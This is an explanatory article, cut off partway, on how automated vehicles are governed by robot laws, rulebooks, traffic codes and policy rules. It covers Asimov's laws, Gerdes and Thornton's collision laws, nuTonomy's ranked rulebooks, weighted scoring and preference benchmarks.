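# Rules, robot laws and policy for automated vehicles among pedestrians and other drivers

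## What it means to govern a driving machine by rules

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is switched on. The driver's seat may therefore be empty. These vehicles share the street with other road users, which means anyone nearby who is not using them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Most of their encounters are routine. For example, a woman stands at the kerb on a residential corner with no signal or painted crossing, and an automated vehicle with nobody at the wheel comes towards her at 40 km/h. If a person were driving, the woman would look for the driver's face. The driver might lift a hand or ease off the accelerator, and one of them would go first.

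When a vehicle has no driver, somebody has to settle beforehand what a driver and a pedestrian would have settled on the spot. This includes whether the vehicle must stop for the pedestrian, whether she will know that it is going to stop, and who is responsible if it hits her. Traffic codes differ on when a vehicle must stop, and many are clearer about a person already crossing than about one who is only waiting. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have all tried to deal with these questions by writing rules, but they do not all mean the same thing by a rule, and they disagree about how much of the encounter a written rule can cover.

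### How the machine drives

Engineers usually divide the work of an ADS into four steps, which the software repeats many times a second. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions, speeds and probable types. Prediction estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds. Planning generates possible paths for the vehicle and selects one, and control converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

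Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, points out that a vehicle that has correctly classified a pedestrian at the kerb must still predict whether she will step into the road or stay on the pavement. This prediction is the hard part. A passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor trailer needs eight, and nobody can predict the movements of everyone nearby with certainty over that long. The vehicle can't safely guard against everything that might happen either. Goodall gives the example of a driver who approaches a stopped queue at high speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until he turns, his movement looks exactly like the start of a rear-end collision. An automated driving system with no model of what drivers normally do would have to take evasive action against many such manoeuvres a day, which would itself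 be dangerous.

A rule acts mainly at the planning step. If the rule is "stop for a pedestrian who is waiting to cross", the planner can discard every path that takes the vehicle past her without stopping, or penalize such paths heavily. But the rule's condition is yes-or-no, while the earlier steps produce probabilities. Suppose perception gives a 95% chance that an object is a pedestrian, and prediction gives a 30% chance that a pedestrian standing like this wants to cross. The chance that the rule applies is then 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5%. If an engineer sets the threshold for stopping at 10%, the vehicle will stop for her, but also for many people who are waiting for a bus. At a threshold of 50%, it will drive past her. The rule's wording does not specify the threshold, which affects how the vehicle treats her as much as the wording does.

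Designers can place rules at the other steps too. They can require the prediction software to assume that a child near the kerb may run out, or cap the speed that the control software will accept. But they cannot write a rule that responds to a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed.

### Levels of automation, and where driverless vehicles run

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. At both levels the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 an automated driving system (ADS) drives under certain conditions, and a person must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no such person on the roads and at the speeds, in the weather and under the other conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system would be able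 to drive anywhere a human can.

Level 2 systems were in 70.5% of new passenger vehicles in China by July 2026, according to a Chinese ministry official cited in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026). A human is still the driver in those cars, but at Level 3 it is less clear who is driving. Goodall doubted that the person in the seat could make hard decisions at short notice, because an emergency can be over before they have time to react. American highway designers allow a driver 7 to 14 seconds, or 200 to 400 metres at 100 km/h, to perceive and react to something unusual. The ADS would keep control in the meantime, so it would make the decision by default.

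The driverless services that carry the public in late 2026 are Level 4 taxis. They operate commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, and Level 5 is not in sight, according to *Autonomous vehicles* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities and provides over 500,000 paid driverless trips a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported fully driverless rides by its Apollo Go service in Shenzhen and Dubai. Its claimed footprint of 30 cities includes places such as London, where it is still testing. Europe is further behind. Pony AI, another Chinese operator, began driverless trial rides in Zagreb in September, for invited passengers only, and had 2,768 robotaxis in total at the end of that month, according to its Hong Kong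 stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The figures for individual companies are self-reported.

### Three kinds of rule

Asking whom a rule addresses clears up much of the confusion about "rules for robots". A robot law is a general command to the machine, such as never to pass within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 20 km/h, which designers build into the way the machine chooses actions. Legislators wrote traffic rules, the legal rules of the road, for human drivers, who can read them, remember them and fear a fine. A policy rule is a duty that a state or a standards body places on the company that makes or operates the vehicle.

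California provided an example of a policy rule in November 2026. On the 5th, three Waymo vehicles with no driver entered a freeway construction zone, and on the 6th another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from operating or testing driverless vehicles on California freeways until it demonstrates effective corrective action, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said that the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended its freeway rides in every market where it offered them. The order applies to the company and doesn't specify a software change, but the obvious way to comply is to remove freeways from the routes the planner may choose, which would turn the policy rule into a robot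 law inside the vehicle.

Traffic rules also reach the machine indirectly. Somebody at the company reads the duty to yield, decides what it requires at a corner without markings, and writes or trains that into the ADS. If the translation is poor, the vehicle can follow its robot law perfectly and still break the traffic rule, with nobody on board to notice. This affects who is responsible for what happens to the woman at the kerb. Nobody can usefully fine a machine, and a traffic rule that presupposes a driver may apply to no one in an empty car. That leaves the company, and a state that wants to hold it to account needs policy rules to do so.

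### Rules and standards

Lawyers also use "rule" in a narrower sense, in contrast to a standard. A rule fixes the required conduct in advance, as a speed limit of 50 km/h does. A standard requires reasonable conduct, such as driving with due care, and a judge or an officer decides afterwards whether a driver met it. A driver can know the speed limit before setting out, and the police can use a radar gun to check compliance, but 50 km/h is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road at dawn. Due care fits every case, but nobody knows exactly what it requires until a judge or an officer decides.

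Goodall takes an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin in which a tree branch lies across the lane and nothing is coming the other way. A reasonable person crosses the double yellow line and drives around it. A vehicle programmed to follow the law would wait until somebody cleared the branch. Programmers could add an exception for obstructions, but the software would then need definitions of "obstruction" and "safe" that work for a perception system that is never completely certain. Legal theorists use the term "open texture" for the fact that a word's application to new cases is not settled in advance. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who says the data show automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers, commented similarly after the freeway incidents. In remarks relayed by WFTV in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), he said the vehicles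 identify what is on the roadway very well but many times "can't understand context".

Engineers still have to do this work when the law sets a standard. A judge applies due care after the event, with the facts laid out and time to think, but a planner needs a test it can compute in real time. So whoever implements a standard in code converts it into thresholds, like the 10% or 50% at the kerb. Defenders of written rules can fairly reply that this is an improvement, because people can inspect a written threshold but not a human driver's sense of what is reasonable. Goodall partly agrees. He thinks the ethical problem would be solved if legislators wrote enough law to cover the vast majority of ethical situations, in terms a computer could process, but he adds that existing law is nowhere near that.

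### Trust and trustworthiness

Rules also matter to the woman because they might let her predict the vehicle. Her trust is what she feels or does, such as stepping off the kerb or staying put and waving the vehicle past. The vehicle is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, and her trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the vehicle is. She may be hit if she trusts it too much, and if she trusts it too little, she delays herself and everyone behind the vehicle that has stopped for her.

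How far people should trust an automated vehicle depends on the situation. Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles in each year since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), although the number of crashes in the county tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. That record might give a pedestrian on a city street some comfort, but a road worker on a California freeway should not have relied on it, because the Department of Motor Vehicles found that the vehicles had repeatedly driven into active construction zones.

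Evidence of trustworthiness is also slow to gather. According to Goodall, an automated passenger vehicle would have to drive 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash before one could say with 99% confidence that it is safer than a human driver. If fatal crashes happen at random at a steady rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−rd), which falls to 1% when d is about 4.6/r. His figure therefore corresponds to a human rate of roughly one fatal crash per 105 million kilometres. Baidu reports that its Apollo Go fleet had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of October 2026, so distances of this order are now within reach, though that total may include driving with a safety operator on board, and the software has changed along the way. The woman at the kerb doesn't have these figures to hand, so she has to judge by the vehicles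 she has met before, and perhaps by the video of the one that tried to pass the highway patrol.

### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically, as distinct from the ethics of the people who use them. Popular discussion tends to apply it only to the rare crash in which a vehicle must hit one person or another. Goodall argues that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, and that ordinary driving does so constantly. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room shifts some of the cyclist's risk to himself and any oncoming traffic. An ADS that slows from 40 to 20 km/h for the last 50 metres before a pedestrian at the kerb delays its passengers by about four and a half seconds and cuts its braking distance to a quarter, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Somebody has to decide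 whether the added safety for people at the kerb is worth that delay.

There are two broad ways to put such a decision into a machine. In the top-down approach, people state the principles and the machine applies them. The principles may be prohibitions, of which Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the best known, or a quantity for the machine to maximise. Goodall describes an early maximising program, called Jeremy, which scored each possible outcome by multiplying the user's numerical estimates of how intense the benefit or harm would be, how long it would last and how probable it was. Anyone can inspect such a method and dispute its inputs. Goodall objects to prohibitions because applying them takes common sense, while computers interpret them literally, and because somebody must first articulate a morality on which people have never fully agreed. The point about literalness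 has weakened since 2014, because some software can now cope with loosely worded instructions, but a planner's code still applies its conditions literally.

In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns its behaviour from examples. Several of the systems in Goodall's survey combine this with the top-down approach. The developers of the Metric of Evil, a US Army-funded model for comparing battlefield actions, decided that it would add up the evil of each consequence, then adjusted the weights until its output matched an expert panel's ratings of test cases. Learning now plays a much larger part in driving systems. Tesla uses what The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* describes as an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving. This single model turns sensor data into driving decisions. To get past the limits of human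 driving data, Pony AI also uses reinforcement learning, in which the software drives repeatedly through simulated traffic and adjusts its decisions according to the results.

Neither company presents this as ethics, but the vehicle's behaviour at the kerb depends on its training, so the people who select the examples and decide which results to reward are making moral choices. If the drivers in the videos rarely stopped for people waiting at unmarked corners, a model that imitates them will rarely stop either, unless its trainers correct for it. The code will also contain no written rule that the woman or a court could cite.

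Goodall expected automated vehicles to need a combination of ethical theories, and took his model from radiation protection. In that field, exposure must be justified and optimised, and separate limits cap each person's dose, however much others would gain from a higher one.

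## Ranking the laws inside the vehicle: from Asimov to rulebooks

The best-known robot laws come from Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself, except where that conflicts with the First or Second. Asimov ranked the laws, so when two of them conflict, the robot must follow the higher-ranked one.

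In *Machine Ethics*, an overview of research on ethical robots, Winfield, Michael and colleagues remark that nobody has seriously proposed building real robots to follow Asimov's laws. Goodall (2014) notes in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that Asimov wrote the laws as a literary device to show what is wrong with such a code.

Goodall replaces "robot" with "automated vehicle" and reads the laws as literally as a computer would. Sudden braking can give the passengers whiplash, so the First Law forbids it, even to avoid a collision. Leaving the driveway exposes people to some risk of injury, so the vehicle may refuse to shift into gear. Ranking the laws doesn't resolve the braking case, because failing to brake also violates the First Law by letting somebody come to harm through inaction.

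One could add a rule that permits hard braking when it prevents something worse. Goodall calls adding such rules a somewhat futile task, because vehicles will keep encountering freak accidents and new road designs that no rule covers. His examples count less against ranking than against the First Law's wording. That law treats harm as all or nothing and never defines it. If it recognized degrees of harm, a sore neck would count for less than a crash, and the vehicle could brake. Engineers who adopted the idea of ranked laws have mostly worked on how the laws treat harm.

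### From harm to collision

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, kept Asimov's structure and replaced "harm" with "collision". To obey a law about harm, a vehicle would have to predict injuries, and its sensors often can't supply the information that this takes, such as a person's posture. To obey a law about collisions, it only has to sort objects into types and stay clear of them. Their three laws are, in substance:

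1. An automated vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that would break the first law.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that would break the first or second.

Under these laws the vehicle can brake hard and leave the driveway. It also has no duty to enter a crash that would not otherwise involve it, because the laws drop the clause about inaction.

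Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that this clarity has drawbacks. A minor injury to a pedestrian might harm society less than serious property damage, but the laws always put the pedestrian first. Gerdes and Thornton think people might accept an occasional worse outcome in return for vehicles that plainly respect human life. A vehicle could also obey all three laws while avoiding a collision in a way that causes two other cars to crash. Because the laws rank types of collision, they give no guidance when every available path hits a pedestrian.

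Asimov's law of obedience has also dropped out, but the question of when a vehicle should obey a person remains. Every automated vehicle that Gerdes and Thornton knew of had an emergency switch that returned control to the person inside, which puts human orders above everything else. They ask, without answering, whether a vehicle that predicts an imminent crash should hand control to somebody who may have been reading.

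### Constraints and costs

The software that steers a vehicle commonly works by optimisation. It predicts where each possible set of steering and braking commands would take the vehicle over the next few seconds, gives each one a cost, and carries out the cheapest. Gerdes and Thornton give a simple example:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the distance between the vehicle and its intended path at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j. The first sum grows when the vehicle strays from its path, and the second grows when it steers abruptly. An engineer chooses the weights C₁ and C₂. With a high C₂, the vehicle will drift somewhat off its path to keep the steering gentle.

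Gerdes and Thornton would make avoiding a collision with a pedestrian a constraint, which removes every path that leads to a collision before the vehicle compares costs. They advise against relying on a third cost term with an enormous weight. When one cost is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation can become numerically unstable and produce rapidly changing or extreme commands. Such a weight also misrepresents the aim, because it treats a collision as a fixed multiple of a jerk of the wheel, such as a million times worse, and people don't think of collisions that way.

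Constraints can conflict, leaving no path that satisfies them all. The usual remedy is a slack variable. Suppose the vehicle must keep one metre away from a cyclist. The engineer changes the required distance to 1 − s metres and adds a large penalty on s, so that s stays at zero as long as some path leaves a full metre. When none does, the software accepts the smallest shortfall it can find. To rank the three laws, the engineer penalizes slack on the first most heavily and slack on the third least. The laws are therefore absolute as long as the vehicle can keep them all, but when it can't, their order depends on the penalty weights.

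Traffic rules could be a fourth law, which the vehicle obeys unless doing so conflicts with the other three. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that this fits the way people drive. Drivers roll through stop signs, which caused trouble for Google's early test vehicles when they waited for others to stop. Drivers also exceed the speed limit by a few miles per hour and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car. They seem to treat a traffic rule as one consideration to weigh alongside delay and the chance of a ticket.

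Treating lane edges as hard constraints or as costs leads to different behaviour. In Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder meets an obstacle that blocks its lane. When both edges of the lane are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and adds to the obstruction for the drivers behind it. When the edges are costs, the car goes round. A low cost on the centre line, suitable where overtaking is legal, sends it to the left, while the constraint against collisions stops it from pulling out into oncoming traffic. Where the car can't see far enough ahead to pass on the left, a high cost on the centre line and a lower one on the shoulder send it to the right.

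The fourth law would not have let the car move, because it permits a breach only to avoid a collision, and a car waiting behind an obstacle isn't about to hit anything. Treating the rule as a cost lets the car move, but it also means that a large enough benefit will outweigh the rule anywhere. Gerdes and Thornton find a machine that systematically bends the law "somewhat unsettling", and whether the law would excuse it is a separate question.

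### How a rulebook works

Engineers at the automated-vehicle company nuTonomy proposed a way to rank many rules without turning them all into penalties. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rulebook as a set of scored driving rules with a priority order, which the planner uses to compare possible paths.

Each rule is a function that takes a path, including the predicted movements of everyone nearby, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h as an example. A naive rule would score 0 if the vehicle stays below the limit and 1 if it doesn't, but then a vehicle that has to exceed the limit briefly has no reason to slow down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied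 by the largest excess. These two scores can rank the same paths differently. In an invented example, one path reaches 75 km/h and is over the limit for 2 seconds, while another reaches 46 km/h and is over it for 20 seconds. The first path is better on time alone, at 2 against 20, but the second is better when time is multiplied by the largest excess, at 20 against 60.

For any two rules, the people who write the rulebook can then place one above the other, give them equal rank, or leave them unranked. Mathematicians call this ordering a preorder.

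Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better. When the rules are ranked in a single line, the comparison works like alphabetical order. The planner compares the paths on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Under this strict priority, no gain on a lower rule can justify any loss on a higher one.

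Unlike a controller with hard constraints, a rulebook never excludes a path, so the planner can still take the least bad one when every path is terrible.

### A van in the lane

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four rules for a vehicle that finds an obstacle in its lane. Blockage penalizes a path that leaves the vehicle stuck behind the obstacle, lane keeping penalizes crossing the lane boundary, obstacle clearance penalizes passing too close to the obstacle, and path length penalizes distance driven.

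In an example with invented numbers, a parked van takes up 1.3 m of a 3.5 m lane. The automated vehicle is 1.8 m wide, so it can pass within the lane with 0.4 m to spare, but the clearance rule requires 1 m.

| Path | Blockage | Metres over the line | Clearance shortfall (m) | Length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop half a metre behind the van | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 30.0 |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 60.1 |
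| c: cross the line a little | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 60.2 |
| d: cross the line further | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 60.4 |

A rulebook could rank blockage highest and length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance between them but unranked against each other. Path a then loses to all the others because it alone violates the top rule. Path c beats d because it crosses the line by less and is no worse on blockage or clearance. Paths b and c can't be compared, because they tie on blockage, b is worse on clearance, and c is worse on lane keeping. An ADS that follows this rulebook may take either b or c.

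Someone has to add a ranking to settle the choice. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the planner eliminates a on blockage, then c and d on lane keeping, and takes b. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it eliminates a, then b, and chooses c over d because c crosses the line by less. Censi and colleagues tested both orders in the planning software for their research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planned path stayed inside the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping came first, and crossed the line when clearance did.

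The three ways to refine a rulebook are to add a ranking of this kind, to merge rules of equal rank into one, and to add a new rule below all the existing ones. Censi and colleagues proved that none of these can reverse a preference between paths that the earlier rulebook had fixed. So a country could publish a short rulebook, a city could add local rules to it, and a manufacturer could fill in the rest. A new rule inserted at the top, however, could reverse preferences set by the rules below it.

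### Strict priority or a weighted sum

Many tools for evaluating driving software instead multiply each rule's score by a weight and add up the results, so several small advantages can outweigh a serious violation.

Paths b and c can be compared again with more invented numbers. Each metre of missing clearance adds 10 penalty points, so b, which is 0.6 m short, gets 6.0. Path c crosses the line by 0.6 m at 4 points a metre, which adds 2.4. It also requires a two-second wait for an oncoming car (2.0 points) and a sharper turn of the wheel (1.7), and it is slightly longer (0.1), for a total of 6.2. Each of c's penalties is well below 6.0, but together they exceed it. The vehicle therefore takes b and passes 40 cm from the side of the van, where somebody may be about to open a door. Under the clearance-first rulebook it would take c, however many small penalties c incurred.

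The engineer can double the weight on clearance, which raises b's penalty to 12, so the vehicle chooses c. But if the oncoming traffic takes eight seconds to clear instead of two, c's penalty is 12.2 and the vehicle squeezes past again. A weight protects a rule reliably only if the smallest violation that matters, multiplied by that weight, exceeds the largest total penalty the lower rules could produce.

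If each rule is scored only as kept or broken, a weighted sum can reproduce strict priority exactly. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives each broken rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. Four rules ranked in a single line get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking all three lower rules adds up to 7, which is still less than the 8 for breaking the top one. However, this scoring treats a missing centimetre of clearance the same as a missing metre. Fixed weights no longer guarantee strict priority when violations are scored by degree, because a lower-ranked violation such as delay can grow without limit and eventually outweigh a higher-ranked one.

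Strict priority has the opposite fault, because a tiny gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose that a vehicle passing the van at 0.99 m could return to its lane at once, while passing at 1.00 m would keep it in the oncoming lane for another 50 m. If clearance ranks first, the vehicle must drive the extra 50 m to gain one centimetre, which few drivers would do. The fault gets worse if the top rule is based on the probability of a collision, because a tiny difference in an uncertain estimate would then override everything else.

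So in practice designers combine ranking with weighting. When Censi and colleagues merge rules of equal rank, they allow a weighted sum of the two scores. They tried this on a vehicle that had to change lanes shortly before a junction, with one rule against changing lanes too late and another against sharp turns. The weight determined which path the planner took. In such a rulebook, the planner may not sacrifice a higher-ranked rule to satisfy a lower-ranked one, but engineers still have to choose the weights within each rank.

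### Planners that give up the lowest rules first

Comparing four paths by hand is easy, but a planner has to find a good path among infinitely many. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, built a controller that does this by giving up the lowest-ranked rules first. Every rule belongs to a class, and the classes are ranked in a single order, so any two rules can be compared. In their example, collision avoidance is in the top class, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle class, and comfort is at the bottom.

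The controller first looks for a motion that satisfies every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes comfort, then the middle class alone, then both together. It considers a collision only if all of these fail. Whenever it relaxes a rule, it still tries to keep the violation small. If two paths break rules in the same class, it prefers the one whose worst violation is smaller. In the example, a path with a worst score of 0.35 in the middle class is better than one with 0.40.

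Each optimisation step usually took less than a hundredth of a second, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each added class. Three classes give eight combinations and twelve would give 4,096, though the controller stops at the first one that works.

Xiao and colleagues also used the procedure to test driving that has already happened. An examiner uses the controller to search for a better path than the recorded one under the same rules, and the recorded path fails if the controller finds one. Taken literally, this test would fail a vehicle for being slightly worse than the best possible path, and human drivers would rarely pass. Xiao and colleagues suggest a "provisional pass" for such cases.

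The order of the rules can also encode blame. In another experiment by Censi and colleagues, the planner registered two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, both moving slowly towards the car, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 m to stop and could not avoid a crash. With a single rule against all collisions, scored by speed at impact, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two and ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above those caused by others. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. This order might reduce the manufacturer's liability while increasing the danger to the people in both cars.

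Outside such staged scenarios, rule-breaking is common. Chang and colleagues searched simulated traffic for conditions that would make two driving programs break any of 19 rules, which range from collisions to passenger comfort. In ordinary scenes without pedestrians, a simple hand-written planner broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs, and a program trained by reinforcement learning did so in 96.9%. These figures don't indicate accident rates, because the search was designed to find failures and many of the violations were presumably trivial. In scenes based on California collision reports, again without pedestrians, the hand-written planner did worse than the learned program, with an average violation score of 0.47 against 0.25, on a scale where 1 means breaking every rule.

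### Comparing rule orders with human judgement

Since the order of the rules decides so much, it is worth checking whether people agree with it. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked multiple annotators which of two drives they preferred. They then compared models trained on these answers with a rulebook they had written by hand without looking at them. They concluded that the rulebook was easy to interpret "without excessively sacrificing performance", and that the answers pointed to rules it lacked.

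Chang and colleagues later used the same data to test their own rulebook. Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, far too many to examine, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Safety-critical rules came first, followed by rules about the structure of the road, such as staying on the correct side. Next came non-urgent rules that make driving safer, then rules that make the vehicle predictable to others, then precautions. Progress and comfort came last, and could not be tested because of limitations in the data.

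| Method | Agreement with people's preferences (%) |
|---|---|
| Rulebook of Chang and colleagues | 80.9 ± 1.8 |
| The same, with tuned thresholds | 81.8 ± 2.0 |
| Rulebook of Helou and colleagues, with a decision tree | 78.4 ± 2.8 |
| Logistic regression, trained on the answers | 79.1 ± 2.5 |
| Random forest, trained on the answers | 82.3 ± 2.4 |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so all of these methods capture a good deal of what people prefer. The ranges overlap too much to show which method is best, but a hand-written order does roughly as well as models that learned from the answers, and anyone can read it. No method should be expected to reach 100%, since the median annotator agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time.

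Chang and colleagues then let the order differ from one scenario to the next, with safety-critical rules always on top. Agreement rose to about 85% when only neighbouring groups could swap places, and to about 86% when any two could. Some improvement was to be expected, because they chose these orders to fit people's answers in the same scenarios. In one scenario where the order changed, several pedestrians walked up close to the vehicle. The default order favoured a swerve or lane change to restore the clearance, but most annotators wanted the vehicle to keep its course because the pedestrians had closed the distance. The rule measured only the clearance in metres, while the annotators apparently also cared about who had reduced it.

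How individual rules were scored also affected the results. Chang and colleagues kept the order of the rules the same but checked only whether the vehicle's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road. This changed 69 of the rulebook's preferences and lowered agreement from 81.0% to 79.0%.

The van in the lane exposes a larger gap. Censi and colleagues put blockage at the top of their four rules, so their vehicle goes around the van. Chang and colleagues' default order puts progress below the rules about the road, so on a two-way street their vehicle would wait behind the van indefinitely. The test left out progress, so its 81% agreement doesn't show which order people would prefer.

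More recent work suggests that people favour going round a stopped vehicle. *DriveCritic* (2025) is a dataset built around cases where a rule-based driving score and human preference tend to differ. In one group of cases, human drivers had received a lane-keeping score of zero, sometimes because they had briefly left their lane to pass a stopped vehicle. In another, they had lost points for slow progress when caution was appropriate. All the preferences came from one expert with over five years of research experience in the field. In examples from *DriveJudge* (2026), a dataset with a similar purpose, crossing a double yellow line because of a stopped truck counts as reasonable, but driving in the opposite lane for too long counts as unreasonable. A fixed ranking of lane keeping against progress can't produce both judgments unless the lane-keeping rule allows short crossings.

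*DriveJudge* also removed pairs of paths from the *DriveCritic* data when neither path was clearly better. That makes sense for a benchmark, since a forced choice between two good paths is mostly noise. But a high score on the remaining pairs shows agreement only on the cases that people find easy.

People also read priorities into driving where nobody has written any. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo vehicle that swerved, almost into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the second as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. For a vehicle driven by an end-to-end system, though, such a ranking is only an observer's description of the vehicle's behavior, and the system may contain no list of priorities that an engineer could reorder.

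### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues argue that priorities about safety and liability are too important to leave to engineers. They want national or even global regulation to set these priorities after an informed public debate, and would let manufacturers treat the rest as implementation details. The number of rules would be manageable. The company's own software used about 15 in a limited operating area, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They considered every ranking among the groups open to discussion, except that human safety comes first.

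The line between public priorities and implementation details is hard to draw, however. Whether clearance outranks lane keeping, which looks like a detail, determines how close the vehicle passes to a delivery driver climbing out of a van and how far it intrudes on a cyclist coming the other way. Neither of them chose the vehicle's manufacturer, which is a reason to settle more of the rule order in public than Censi and colleagues suggest.

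A single public ranking would also cause problems, because the right ranking depends on the situation. Chang and colleagues would let an ambulance on duty put progress above the rules about the road, and give more weight to precautions when a vehicle's brakes are weak. A regulator who accepts this must decide when the vehicle may switch from one ranking to another, which means defining terms such as "dense traffic" for a machine.

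The regulator can't use the ranking method to determine which order is right, because the mathematics works equally well for any order. Refinement is guaranteed to preserve earlier preferences, including bad ones. Preference data helps, but the researchers have to decide whom to ask, and a majority of annotators might favour a path that shifts risk onto cyclists if few of them cycle.

Gerdes and Thornton hoped, more modestly, that writing priorities as costs and constraints would let programmers, regulators and road users discuss them openly. A ranked list of rule names does allow that. But the thresholds and scoring formulas behind each rule are harder to discuss, and a public debate about the order of the rules could easily leave those details to the engineers.

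## Turning traffic law into code, and knowing when to break it

Many of the rules in a rulebook come from a traffic code, which relies on drivers to judge what counts as an emergency or a reasonable distance. Engineers have to define these terms before a vehicle can use the code. They also have to decide whether the vehicle may ever break the resulting rules.

### Why a traffic code is not a program

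Henry Prakken, a specialist in artificial intelligence and law, studied the problem using Dutch traffic law. Its rules are precise by legal standards because drivers have to coordinate quickly, but a programmer who copied them into software line by line would soon have problems.

Exceptions are one difficulty in turning traffic law into code. Dutch drivers must keep as far to the right as possible, except in a motorway traffic jam or when a police officer waves them to the left. The programmer has to collect such exceptions from different articles of the law and attach them to the rule. Logicians have well-tested methods for this, but the resulting rule covers only the exceptions somebody has listed. The vehicle must also be able to tell an officer directing traffic from a pedestrian waving to a friend.

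Rules also conflict. Dutch law settles many conflicts, for example by putting an officer's directions above signs and temporary signs above permanent ones. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) notes that Prakken saw software would need an explicit priority order like this, which Censi and colleagues later formalised in rulebooks. Legislators have left other conflicts open. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must each let one car in. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) point out in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that the German code doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first. Drivers may not force the merge if nobody lets them in, and courts often split the blame if there is a crash.

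Many terms in traffic law have an open texture. In the Netherlands, a yellow light means stop, unless the vehicle is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Drivers may use the motorway shoulder only in an emergency, and must give way to people who move with difficulty. People can easily apply these terms in most cases, even though they are hard to define.

Finally, Dutch law imposes a general duty not to endanger others on the road or impede traffic. This duty covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides a specific rule when following that rule would cause danger. Avoiding danger can also conflict with keeping traffic moving. In 2015, police in California stopped a Google test car that was driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed for safety, but the officer thought it was obstructing traffic.

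According to D'Amato and colleagues, Prakken found such questions of reasonableness harder than conflicts between rules, and suggested that industry standards could help define what is reasonable. That would give engineers something to program, but whoever wrote the standards would then decide how much danger or delay the law allows.

### Guaranteeing, reasoning and training

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) lists the options that Prakken considered for making a vehicle obey traffic law. Engineers can build the vehicle so that it cannot break the law, give it a model of the law to reason with, or train it to drive lawfully.

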